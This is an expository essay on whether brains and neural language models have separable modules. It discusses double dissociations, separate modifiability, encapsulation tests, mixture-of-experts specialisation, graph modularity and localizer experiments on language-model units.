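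The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice showed that the lesions have to be compared with each other on each task, which means reading down the columns of the table. Each lesion must leave one task in better shape than the other lesion does, and the scores of 50 against 87 and 88 against 55 meet that condition. If the lesions differ only in which task is worst, a single process could still support both tasks. Suppose agreement withstands mild damage to that process but then collapses, while plausibility declines steadily. Mild damage might leave agreement at 85 per cent and plausibility at 70, and severe damage might leave them at 52 and 60. The worst task differs, but both scores are lower after severe damage, so the amount of damage explains the results.

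### What damage alone can't settle

A crossover like this rules out a single process with a single scale of damage, but it doesn't show that each task has its own process. The tasks may share most of their machinery and differ in a few components, or they may both use the same two components but depend on them to different degrees. Shallice gave an example of a double dissociation without any relevant components. One person has a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of vision and sees perfectly at 9 degrees, while another has the reverse problem. The cells that cover the two spots belong to one continuous map.

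David Plaut published the best-known example of a double dissociation in a neural network in 1995. He used a network that he and Shallice had built to imitate deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people may read "forest" as "tree". The network maps a word's letters to its meaning, then its meaning to its sound. The meaning layer has 98 units, each standing for one feature, and a loop of "clean-up" units pulls an approximate pattern of features towards the exact meaning of a known word. According to Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words. Removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Two patients had shown the same contrast. One read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, and the other read 13 per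 cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones.

No part of this network is reserved for concrete or abstract words. Its designers gave concrete words more features, and richer patterns benefit more from the clean-up loop, so concrete words came to depend more on the loop and abstract words more on the direct path from the letters. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that someone using standard neuropsychological reasoning would have inferred separate modules for the two kinds of word. The lesions did reveal a real division of labour, between reaching an approximate meaning and cleaning it up, but performance on the two kinds of word was a poor guide to it. Bullinaria thinks the only remaining disagreement is whether to call the two lesion sites modules.

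Small networks can also produce misleading double dissociations. Bullinaria and Nick Chater found that this happened in some early networks because single units had so much influence that each acted as a module. When they used larger networks, in which no connection contributed much to any output, they found only single dissociations. Items that followed a regular pattern survived damage better than exceptions, whatever the researchers removed. Avoiding the artefact took tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required.

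This result supports the inference, since it suggests that a double dissociation is hard to get from a network that spreads its processing evenly. But Bullinaria also reports that frequent irregular items can doubly dissociate from rare regular ones, even in a large network without modules. This can happen because frequency protects an item from damage just as regularity does, and the balance between the two depends on the kind of damage. The same problem could arise with the rusty keys, because "is" and "are" are among the most common words in English and "rusty" is not. A fair test would need adjectives and verbs of similar frequency, or at least a check that frequency doesn't predict which answers the lesions make wrong.

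Double dissociations can also arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, built a network with a single mechanism and argue that its apparent double dissociations were the tails of a bell curve. Suppose random lesions of a certain size affect two tasks, agreement and plausibility, equally on average, but the gap between the scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Out of 1,000 lesions, about 23 will leave agreement more than 20 points ahead, and about 23 will leave plausibility ahead by as much. A researcher who reports one of each has a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists are exposed to this problem because the most striking patients become the most famous. Researchers studying a network can run all 1,000 lesions and see how unusual the chosen two are.

 

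Even a reliable dissociation is between tasks, which are not the same as the processes that carry them out. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip, disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the others stopped only one game, so a researcher could label one a *Donkey Kong* transistor and another a *Space Invaders* transistor.

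Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in an addition, and the pattern of losses would be unlikely to extend to other games. They add that the lesions could have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. Removing a part might disrupt agreement in "The keys on the cabinet are" because the part does something as general as skipping over a prepositional phrase. If the part handles agreement itself, removing it should also disrupt agreement in "The keys are", which has no phrase to skip.

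Defenders of double dissociation can accept all of these cases. Davies argues that neuropsychologists never needed a double dissociation to prove that modules are separate. Like other scientists, they infer the best available explanation, and the strength of the inference depends on how good the rival explanations are. KF was good evidence because the leading theory of memory could not explain such a patient. Chater, a critic, denies that double dissociation can reliably uncover cognitive structure as an abstract principle, but agrees that each case should be judged on its merits. Even a single dissociation can be informative. For example, some patients read familiar words well but invented ones badly, a pattern that certain networks have difficulty reproducing.

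Davies's position seems right, and the inference is in some ways safer in a network than in a brain. Neuropsychologists have to assume that two patients had similarly organised minds before their injuries, and that neither mind grew new components afterwards. A researcher can make both lesions in the same network, and its weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it. With controls for frequency, size and chance, a double dissociation is good evidence that the two tasks depend unequally on at least two things that can fail independently, but finding out what those things do takes a different kind of experiment.

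### Changing a process without breaking it

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, asks how to divide the process behind a single task. On this approach, two parts of the process are modules if and only if one can change each without changing the other. The changes should alter how well or in what way a part works, without adding, deleting or replacing any parts.

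Take the task of completing "The keys on the cabinet" with a verb and an adjective. One change is to retrain the network lightly on stories in which keys are made of chocolate. Another is to retrain it on a dialect in which "is" follows plural subjects. If the two processes are separately modifiable, there should be four results:

- The chocolate stories change the adjective.
- The chocolate stories leave the verb alone.
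- The dialect changes the verb.
- The dialect leaves the adjective alone.

Each result helps rule out a misreading of another. The dialect training's effect on the verb shows that the measure of verb choice can detect a change, so a crude measure doesn't explain why the verb stays the same after the chocolate stories. It also shows that the training was strong enough to have an effect, so weak training doesn't explain why the adjective stays the same after it.

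The two findings of no change need as much support as the two findings of change. A test on 20 sentences will often miss a real effect, and researchers would then mistake a non-significant result for evidence that the processes are separate. Sternberg suggests borrowing a method from drug testing, in which researchers decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as none, then show that the true difference is within that range.

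Another test is to make both changes at once. On a camera, raising the exposure removes detail from the clouds and lowering it removes detail from the shadows, so each change spoils one and spares the other even though there is only one dial. Together the two changes cancel out and the picture is fine, whereas two independent faults would have spoiled both the clouds and the shadows. If the two processes are separate, a network that has learned both the dialect and the chocolate stories should write "is" and also treat the keys as chocolate.

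Sometimes researchers have only one measure of the whole task, such as reaction time, which psychologists have often used. If one stage starts when another ends, the total time is the sum of the two, so slowing one by 20 milliseconds adds 20 milliseconds to the total, however long the other takes. Coltheart, in *Methods for modular modelling*, notes that this use of reaction time is designed for stages that run one after the other, while in many current theories information passes from one module to the next before the first has finished.

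A language model spends the same number of steps on every word, so a test has to use its *loss* instead. The loss on an answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer, so a lower loss means a better prediction. If an answer consists of two independent choices, their probabilities multiply, so their losses add.

Suppose the network again chooses among the four continuations from "is rusty" to "are sleepy". The researcher can weaken its number signal, its plausibility signal or both. These are invented losses on the correct answer:

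| | Additive case | Interacting case |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Number signal weakened | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Plausibility signal weakened | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both weakened | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Weakening number adds 0.20 to the loss, and weakening plausibility adds 0.15. If the processes are separate and their losses add, weakening both should give

0.10 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.45

which is the result in the additive case. In the interacting case, the two changes together add 0.70, twice the sum of their separate effects. Weakening number adds 0.20 when plausibility is intact but 0.55 when plausibility is already weak. One explanation is that the network had been using each signal to make up for weakness in the other.

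*How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011) shows that neither an additive nor an interactive pattern settles whether two processes are separate. A single process can produce the additive pattern. Suppose both changes add noise to the same process, four units in one case and three in the other, and each unit raises the loss by 0.05. The losses would again be 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. Separate processes can also seem to interact if the measure is on an unsuitable scale. In the additive case, converting the losses of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.25 to probabilities gives 90.5, 74.1 and 77.9 per cent. Adding the two drops predicts 61.5 per cent after both changes, but a loss of 0.45 is 63.8 per cent, so effects that are additive in loss interact slightly in probability.

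Henson puts more weight on experiments with two measures. Suppose the verb and the adjective both depended on the output of one process, and each measure only rose or only fell as that output increased. A single ordering of the four conditions would then have to fit both measures. No ordering fits if one change affects only the verb and the other affects only the adjective, whether the changes are made separately or together. The retraining experiment is therefore stronger evidence than additive losses. It is also easy to run on a language model, which gives a separate probability for each word.

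Separate processes may still pass information to each other. Suppose one process finds the subject of a sentence and another produces a matching verb. If the subject is plural but the first process wrongly picks "cabinet", the second will produce "is", even though it is working correctly on the input it received. Sternberg therefore advises measuring how a process operates rather than what it operates on. Here, that means testing whether the second process still turns "singular" into "is" and "plural" into "are" after someone alters the first.

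Because information flows from earlier parts of a network to later ones, it is hard to say where a separate process is. Two late parts may carry out the same process and respond differently only because earlier parts send them different inputs. Henson concludes that researchers can then infer only that distinct processes exist in the measured parts or somewhere upstream. This is less of a problem in a transformer than in a brain, because researchers can record every earlier layer.

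### Testing for encapsulation

An agreement process that can be retrained on its own might still use plausibility as an input. An encapsulated one would not. Fodor claimed that the parser uses only sound and grammar, which was specific enough for psycholinguists to test.

Some sentences briefly mislead the reader. In "The defendant examined by the lawyer", readers first take the defendant to be the one examining, so they slow down at "by the lawyer". "The evidence examined by the lawyer" need not mislead them, since evidence can't examine things. In 1986, Fernanda Ferreira and Charles Clifton tracked readers' eyes and found that they slowed down in both cases, as if they hadn't used that fact when parsing the sentence. In 1994, John Trueswell, Michael Tanenhaus and Susan Garnsey objected that some of the nouns in that experiment could have performed the action. With better-chosen nouns, they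 found that plausibility did help readers avoid the wrong parse.

An encapsulated parser can produce an implausible parse, which the rest of the mind can then reject. An effect of plausibility is therefore evidence against encapsulation only if it changes the parse while the parser is still working.

It also matters whether the helpful information could have come from inside the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses experiments in which a cough replaces one sound in a recorded sentence and listeners still hear the missing sound. If the word is "legislatures", they could be filling the gap from a store of English words in the language system. But when only the "eel" of a word is audible, they hear "wheel" if the sentence ends in "axle" and "peel" if it ends in "orange". The store contains both words, so the choice between them suggests that context influences what listeners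 hear.

For a network, researchers can alter the meaning directly and follow the number signal from layer to layer. A test of the agreement process could have these steps:

1. Find the activations that carry the subject's number at "cabinet", and decide which parts of the network belong to the agreement process.
2. Weaken the plural information at "keys" until the network only slightly prefers "are". If the grammar alone gave a confident answer, the process might ignore a hint that it was able to use.
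3. Add a hint that works only through meaning. "Something was jangling" suggests several keys, although its grammar is singular, while "Something was gleaming" gives no clue to their number.
4. Let the network read the "gleaming" version, and patch in the activations from "jangling" before the agreement process begins.
5. Record both the number signal at "cabinet" and the final preference for "are".

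Suppose the preference for "are" over "is" starts at +0.4 in log-probability, which is about 60 per cent for "are" if those are the only two options. If the preference stays there after the patch, the result supports encapsulation, provided that the patch demonstrably conveyed the hint, for instance by making the network answer that the keys were noisy. If the preference rises to +1.5, or about 82 per cent, the number signal helps to show where the hint had its effect. A change in that signal within the agreement process counts against encapsulation. If only the final preference changes, a later process may have combined the hint with the finished result.

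The researcher sets the boundary in the first step so that nobody can later count the fact about jangling as an input to the agreement process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rules this out by not counting as input any information that a system draws on while it operates. Weakening the plural may create an unnatural state. Using a noun like "sheep", which has the same form in the singular and the plural, would avoid this.

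In 2018, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues ran a simpler experiment on recurrent networks, an older type of language model. They replaced the content words of sentences with random words of the same grammatical kind. The networks still chose the verb form well, but not as well as in sensible sentences, so agreement evidently did not depend entirely on meaning. The networks may have used meaning when it was available, or they may only have done worse on unfamiliar combinations of words. The experiment doesn't show which, or at what point either made a difference.

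In a network with few connections, the wiring itself can show that a module is encapsulated, because a module that receives nothing from another can't use its information. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small networks to move through grid worlds and penalised connections for being strong and long. Under a heavy penalty, networks that had to avoid moving obstacles split into independent modules for movement along different axes, and performed moderately worse. In another task, which required going to the correct one of two keys, the modules still shared information about which key was the target. Soligo and colleagues also changed weights directly to check what the modules did, which is close to a test of separate modifiability.

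They measure a module's isolation as the share of its total connection strength that is internal. If its internal connections add up to 8 and its connections with the rest of the network add up to 2, its isolation is 0.8. Isolation is stricter than encapsulation in one respect, because it counts outgoing connections as well as incoming ones. A module that received only its proper input but had strong outgoing connections would be encapsulated but poorly isolated. Dependence can also run in only one direction. For example, processing agreement might not depend on meaning, even if interpreting the sentence depends on agreement.

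### Dependence in development and use

All of these tests examine a network after training. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that two abilities can be dissociable and still depend on each other. They are responding to the view that human thought is independent of language because different brain networks serve the two. Fedorenko and colleagues defend this view.

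A dissociation found only in adults can hide one ability's earlier dependence on another. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle to work out what other people think, while adults who lose language after a stroke show no pronounced deficit in this ability. Language may therefore help to build the ability without being necessary for it later.

A parallel case in human vision is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to people who have measured them. What people know at the moment therefore doesn't seem to affect what they see. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that susceptibility to the illusion varies with culture and age, so years of visual experience in childhood may affect it.

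Lupyan and colleagues extend the argument to language models. They write that grammatical agreement and medical diagnosis probably rely on different mechanisms, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that a model's ability to diagnose patients is independent of language. The model acquired that ability largely from text, and models do better on many tasks when they write out their reasoning before answering.

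This is compatible with processing modularity, which concerns the system after training. It does mean the result of a lesion can depend on how the researcher sets the task. Damage to a model's grammar might leave its diagnoses intact when it answers in one word, but spoil them when it first writes a page of reasoning, because it then has to continue from its own garbled sentences.

To test for dependence in development, researchers would have to train new networks. They could remove every sign of agreement from the training text, so that "is" follows both singular and plural subjects, and check whether a network still learns that keys rust and cats sleep. If it learned these facts as well as a network trained on ordinary English, then learning them would not depend on learning agreement.

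## What can stand in for anatomy in a network without tissue?

Brain tissue comes with divisions that affect how it works. An ordinary artificial network has almost none of them.

### What separates regions of a brain

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) point out in *Seeing Is Believing* that a connection between two neurons in a brain has to cross the space between them, which uses energy, takes up volume and delays the signal. Placing neurons that exchange many signals close together therefore saves energy, space and time. Neighbouring neurons also share a blood supply, so a stroke that blocks one artery kills them together and spares tissue that another artery feeds. For over a century, anatomists have drawn borders on the cortex using differences in the types and layering of cells. The brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which favours keeping neurons quiet when a task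 doesn't need them.

An ordinary network has no such geography. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, A and B, and the output is 3A + 5B. Listing B first gives 5B + 3A, which is the same number. More generally, a simple network computes

output = W₂ · f(W₁ · input)

where f applies the same nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately. Reordering the rows of W₁ reorders the hidden units, and reordering the columns of W₂ to match leaves the output as it was. This is *permutation symmetry*. A layer with only 10 hidden units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Training has no reason to prefer any of them, because the usual penalties on large weights don't depend on the order either. Unit 200 is no nearer to unit 201 than to unit 3,000. The attention heads within a layer can swap places in the same way. Layers can't, because each one works on the results of those before it.

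A unit's position in computer memory is just as arbitrary. Engineers often split a large model across many chips, and sending data farther then takes more time and electricity, but the training loss doesn't include either. It measures how well the model predicts the next word, sometimes with a penalty on large weights. On ordinary hardware, an activation of zero takes as much work to compute as an activation of five, and connections have no length. The network has no equivalent of an artery whose blockage would disable a particular group of units. An MLP also has no cell types, since all its units normally apply the same nonlinear function.

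A stroke removes neurons that already had something in common. A researcher who ablates 40 units has to say why those 40 belong together.

### What researchers use instead

There are six common stand-ins for pieces of tissue, and "separate" means something different for each. The table applies them to agreement ("are") and plausibility ("rusty").

| Part | What would make the two functions separate | Complication |
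|---|---|---|
| Unit | They depend on different sets of units | One unit often responds to several unrelated things |
| Attention head | Different heads fetch the number of "keys" and the fact that keys are metal | A second head may do the same job |
| Layer | The model settles them at different depths | Every token passes through every layer |
| Connection | They use different links between components | A later component can read from any earlier one, so there are very many links |
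| Weight | They depend on different entries of the weight matrices | A single weight does nothing by itself |
| Expert | They depend on different experts | The router chooses experts for tokens, not for functions |

The units inside the MLP are the best candidates for real parts among units. The nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so replacing two of them with two mixtures of them would generally change what the network computes. The coordinates of the residual stream are weaker candidates. Apart from some details of normalisation, one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the network's outputs. This is one reason some researchers look for functions in subspaces instead.

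A connection here is a link between two components, such as a head in layer 3 and the MLP in layer 7, and may involve thousands of weights. Two functions can use the same components but separate connections, as two bus routes can share stops but no roads. Weights allow a finer division, which researchers look for with learned masks or by decomposing the weight matrices.

### Do experts specialise by function?

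Experts look the most like ready-made organs. In a mixture-of-experts model, they are small MLPs that replace a layer's single large one. A router scores the experts for each token and runs only the highest-scoring ones, perhaps 8 out of 128. Skipping the rest saves computation, so these models have a sort of energy budget. Training usually includes a *load-balancing loss*, which pushes the router to use all experts about equally. The designers set the boundaries between experts but don't decide what each one will do.

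*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped tokens by which experts a standard model used for them. The groups included prepositions, proper names, definite articles and copula verbs (forms of "to be"), so the words of "The keys on the cabinet are rusty" would go to quite different experts. Standard models mostly don't have one expert for medicine and another for mathematics.

An expert for forms of "to be" could easily matter more for plausibility than for agreement. The model chooses between "is" and "are" while processing "cabinet", before it sends "are" to an expert. When the expert processes "are", the remaining choice is between "rusty" and "sleepy".

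Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert had contributed strongly to the residual stream and asked for a one-sentence description of the expert's role. A second model used the description to pick out new passages in which the expert was active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1. The researchers also tested 30 experts on sentences written to fit their descriptions. In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time.

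Other evidence suggests that experts are less coherent. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted them into about 50 topics. If an expert had a single domain, its features would all fall into one topic. Instead, they fell into an average of 11.3 topics in one model and 10.8 in another, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment. The proposed explanation is superposition at the level of experts, in which one expert handles unrelated features because they seldom occur together.

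Both papers studied the small model OLMoE-1B-7B, among others, so they may be describing different aspects of the same experts. Herbst and colleagues started from the passages where an expert's output was largest, while Lasy and colleagues looked at everything that helped predict whether the expert was selected. An expert with one strong role and a dozen weak ones would fit both sets of results.

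It is also unclear how much the boundaries between experts add to what the activations already contain. In most models the router is a single matrix, so tokens with similar activations get similar scores. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) conclude that specialisation comes from how the model arranges its activations, and that explaining specialisation is at least as hard as explaining the activations. They put the word "apple" into everyday text and into text about coding. The first layer used mostly the same experts for both, but the choice of experts diverged in later layers as context changed the activations.

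A finer search does find specialisation, but it doesn't follow the boundaries between experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models by how much each contributed to its layer's output on text from a given domain, such as medicine or code, and kept the top 6.25 per cent in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples from different domains. The neurons for one domain were spread over experts that also served other domains, although the router tended to send a domain's text to experts in which its neurons were over-represented.

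The format of the text also mattered. Zhou and colleagues found an overlap of only about 35 per cent between multiple-choice questions and free text from the same category, compared with more than 60 per cent between samples in the same format. Some apparent mathematics neurons may therefore be neurons for multiple-choice mathematics.

Interventions confirm that some experts matter for particular tasks, though the results are single dissociations at best. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, found that most experts had little preference for any domain. But when they turned down the router's scores for the few that favoured recognising emotions in dialogue, the accuracy of one model, Mixtral, fell from 51 to 43 per cent. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that muting the experts it had linked to a model's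 knowledge made two models fail on between a third and a half of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

Most of this work also divides text by domain rather than by syntax and meaning. Sentences about medicine and law both need grammatical agreement, so a model with a perfectly isolated medical expert could still handle agreement and plausibility together inside that expert.

### Measuring separation in the wiring

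One can also ignore the designers' boundaries and look for groups of units with many connections inside the group and few to the rest of the network. Network scientists use *graph modularity*, usually written Q, to score a division of a network into such groups, or communities:

Q = sum over communities of [L_c/m − (k_c/2m)²]

Here m is the number of connections in the whole network, and L_c is the number inside community c. k_c is the sum of the connection counts of the nodes in c. The first term in the brackets is the share of all connections that lie inside the community. The second is roughly the share we would expect if we cut every connection in half and rejoined the loose ends at random. Q is therefore high when communities have more internal connections than expected by chance.

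Take two triangles joined by a single connection between a corner of one and a corner of the other. There are 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 connections, so m = 7. If each triangle is a community, L_c is 3. Two of its corners have two connections and the third has three, so k_c is 7. Each triangle contributes

3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.429 − 0.25 = 0.179

and Q is about 0.36. Putting all six nodes into one community gives 1 − 1 = 0. A poor division can do worse than that. If two free corners of the first triangle go with a free corner of the second, and the other three nodes form the second community, Q is about −0.08. A network's modularity is normally the highest Q that any division achieves, and for neural networks researchers usually replace the number of connections with the sizes of the weights.

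In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used a related measure, the *normalised cut*. It divides the strength of the connections leaving each cluster by the total connection strength of that cluster's units, then adds the results. The two triangles score 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29, and lower scores mean cleaner separation. Uneven weights can create clusters by accident, so the researchers compared each trained network with copies that had each layer's weights shuffled. Several large image classifiers had cleaner clusters than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. A mid-sized classifier usually did no better than its shuffled copies unless its training included both pruning and dropout, which randomly switches off units.

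They also built a task that should encourage separation. Each image contained two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process the two halves independently before adding. Measured relative to shuffled copies, clusters were cleaner in networks trained on this task than in networks trained on images where both halves showed the same digit. Independent functions can therefore affect how the weights cluster.

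In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) then tested whether such clusters do anything distinctive by comparing each one with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. For an unusually large number of clusters, removing the cluster did more harm than removing random sets, but the average cluster was not always more important than a random set. Units in the same cluster also tended to respond to shared features of the input, though not to the same class of image.

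These measures can miss functional separation, or find it where there is none, because a weight's size is a poor guide to what passes through it. Suppose a unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's behaviour, but it can change Q. A unit with a very negative bias may never activate, but its weights still count. If agreement and plausibility use different directions across the same units, a graph of those units will show one community.

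Hod and colleagues also drew connections between units whose activations rise and fall together. This method avoids some of these problems, but correlated units need not affect each other. If plural nouns in the training text refer to metal things more often than singular nouns do, a unit for "plural" and a unit for "metal" will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

Transformers are even harder to turn into a graph. Attention recomputes the strength of the link between words such as "keys" and "cabinet" for each sentence, and the number of possible links grows with the length of the text, so it isn't clear how large the graph should be. For this reason, *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 post, abandoned graph modularity and examined similarities between activations instead. It found no strong evidence for or against modules.

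### Adding anatomy during training

Researchers can also give a network some anatomy by assigning its units positions and charging for distance. In *brain-inspired modular training*, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, units lie in a plane and the training loss includes a connection cost:

connection cost = sum over connections of (length × size of weight)

A weight of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.5 over a distance of 1 and 2 over a distance of 4. The method also occasionally swaps the positions of two units in a layer if that shortens the wiring. Because of permutation symmetry, the swap doesn't affect the network's output.

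One small network, trained to compute two formulas that share no inputs, (x₁ + x₃)³ and x₂² + sin(πx₄), split into two visibly separate modules. A network for recognising handwritten digits reached 98.0 per cent accuracy with the penalty and 98.5 per cent without it. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that this kind of training also made the circuits in a small digit classifier better, sparser and quicker to find.

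Another result shows why visible modules need testing. A network trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 developed three parallel modules. Removing one reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the module. This suggests that the modules did not divide the sums among themselves, because removing one would then have spared the sums handled by the other two. Liu and colleagues interpret the result as something like voting, in which all three modules contribute to every answer and so share a single function.

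Soligo and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning, in the grid-world networks whose modules handled movement along different axes. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units. The researchers gradually increased the connection penalty, removed the weakest connections and then continued training without the penalty. They also used a logarithm in the penalty, which favors keeping fewer connections. An ordinary penalty is the same for one weight of 2 as for two weights of 1. If the penalty is the logarithm of one plus the weight, it is 1.10 for the single weight and 1.39 for the pair.

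The Louvain algorithm, the usual method for finding modules automatically, moves nodes between communities to raise Q. In these networks it split modules apart between layers, partly because each input connects to many units. Soligo and colleagues set the inputs aside at first, then merged neighbouring modules whenever this improved a score that combined isolation with how well the modules matched groups of correlated units.

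They then disabled modules by setting all their parameters to −50. In one network, disabling a module reduced up and down moves by 95 per cent. In a less heavily penalised network, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91 per cent, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42 per cent. Reversing the signs of a module's parameters did more damage than disabling it. Before the intervention, up and down moves led to 37 successes for every failure. The ratio fell to 9 to 1 with the module disabled and to 1 to 103 with its signs reversed. These results are much better evidence of function than the layout alone.

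At the point where modules emerged, success fell by about 12 per cent in the two tasks with moving obstacles, but by only 0.8 per cent in the task of reaching the correct key. The networks also had 89 to 96.5 per cent fewer parameters than those trained without the penalty. These experiments show that separate parts can do such tasks when training rewards separation, but not that networks trained without the penalty have similar parts that are harder to see.

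Training can put experts under a similar pressure without giving them positions. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a model of the same name so that all the tokens in a document must choose their experts from a shared pool, which can differ between documents. The 14-billion-parameter model did about as well as a standard one on most tests and slightly worse on some, and its experts came to group tokens by topics such as health or US politics. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) gets a comparable effect by adding a training objective, while the experts it trained in the ordinary way remained generalists.

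### Two networks side by side

Even perfectly separate parts may mean very little. If we place a network that plays chess beside one that forecasts the weather, and add a switch that sends each input to the right one, we get a single network whose weight matrices contain the two original sets of weights and zeros everywhere else. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, use this construction to argue that a model's ability to do two tasks is no evidence that it does them in the same way. Large models have room for several independent subnetworks. Chemla and Nefdt concede that such considerations "unfortunately trivialize the notion of modularity".

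The construction also weakens arguments in favour of modularity. Any system becomes modular when one attaches something unrelated to it, so finding two separate parts says little by itself. Graph modularity even rewards this. Without the connection between the two triangles, m is 6 and each triangle has L_c = 3 and k_c = 6, so

Q = 2 × [3/6 − (6/12)²] = 0.5

which is higher than the 0.36 for the triangles that do communicate.

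The best answer is that a claim of modularity is about a particular trained network, while the construction only shows what a network could be like. If the trained network really consists of two networks side by side, deleting one should not affect performance on the other's task. Wang, Bhagia and Min ran nearly this experiment. For each subject area in a broad multiple-choice exam, they kept the experts that the model used most and deleted the rest. A standard model scored 42% with all its experts, where guessing would score 25%. It lost about 10 percentage points with a quarter of its experts and about 15 with an eighth. *EMO*, which had the same architecture and training data, lost 1 point and 3 points. Modularity in this sense is not trivial, since one model had much more of it than the other.

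Separation is also easier in the chess and weather example than in language, because a switch can send chess positions to one part of the network and weather maps to another. Sentences can't be divided between syntax and meaning this way, since a sentence like "The keys on the cabinet are rusty" needs both. Agreement and plausibility both depend on identifying "keys" as the subject, and both affect the probabilities of the words that follow, so it could be more efficient for the network to learn shared machinery for them. Finding separate parts for them anyway would be more informative than finding separate parts for two tasks with nothing in common.

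Deleting whole experts tests only for separation along the boundaries between experts, so the standard model's failure does not rule out finer divisions. In the six models Zhou and colleagues studied, 17 to 34 per cent of the neurons exclusive to a domain lay outside the experts in which that domain was over-represented. Keeping only those experts would remove these neurons too.

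## Do language models use different neurons for different abilities?

Most language models have no experts to delete, so researchers look for specialisation in single units instead. Their experiments can support three different claims. A unit is *selective* for language if it responds more strongly to language than to something else. A model *needs* the unit for language if removing it makes the model's language worse. Language is *separate* from arithmetic, at the level of units, if the model can do arithmetic without the units it needs for language, and vice versa. One claim can hold without the others. A unit may respond to every plural noun without affecting the model's output, and a model may need the same unit for both grammatical agreement and arithmetic.

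### A brain-imaging test for language models

Fedorenko and colleagues located each person's language network with what neuroscientists call a *localizer*, in their case a contrast between sentences and nonsense words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran nearly the same test on language models:

1. The model reads 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words ("LUT REE UMLY LOND").
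2. The researchers record every coordinate of the residual stream after every layer. A Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates has 131,072 such units.
3. They compare the size of each unit's activation on sentences and on non-words, using the t-value from a Welch's t-test.
4. They keep the units with the highest t-values. The top 1 per cent is 1,310 units in the Llama model.
5. They set those units to zero, test the model, and compare it with a copy that has lost the same number of randomly chosen units.

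The t-value measures how reliable a difference is:

t = (mean on sentences − mean on non-words) / √(variance on sentences/240 + variance on non-words/240)

AlKhamissi and colleagues removed units from ten language models with up to 13 billion parameters. After losing a random 1 per cent of their units, the models could still continue "The quick brown fox" sensibly. When the researchers instead removed the 1 per cent most selective for language, one model repeated the word "fool" and another produced fragments of unrelated text. Removing only the top 0.125 per cent, or 164 units in the Llama model, lowered scores on three sets of language tests. The effect was 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for removing random units.

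The units also behaved like the human language network on new material. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or to sentences with invented nouns and verbs, and least to scrambled non-words. They responded weakly to equations and computer code.

These results are evidence that some units respond selectively to language and, if the lesions were a fair test, that the model needs them. They are not evidence that language is separate from the model's other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails at any task put to it in words. By contrast, people whose brain damage is confined to the language network can often still do arithmetic. The localizer also can't separate syntax from meaning, because the non-words have neither. For example, a unit that helps choose "are" and a unit that helps choose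 "rusty" could both pass the test.

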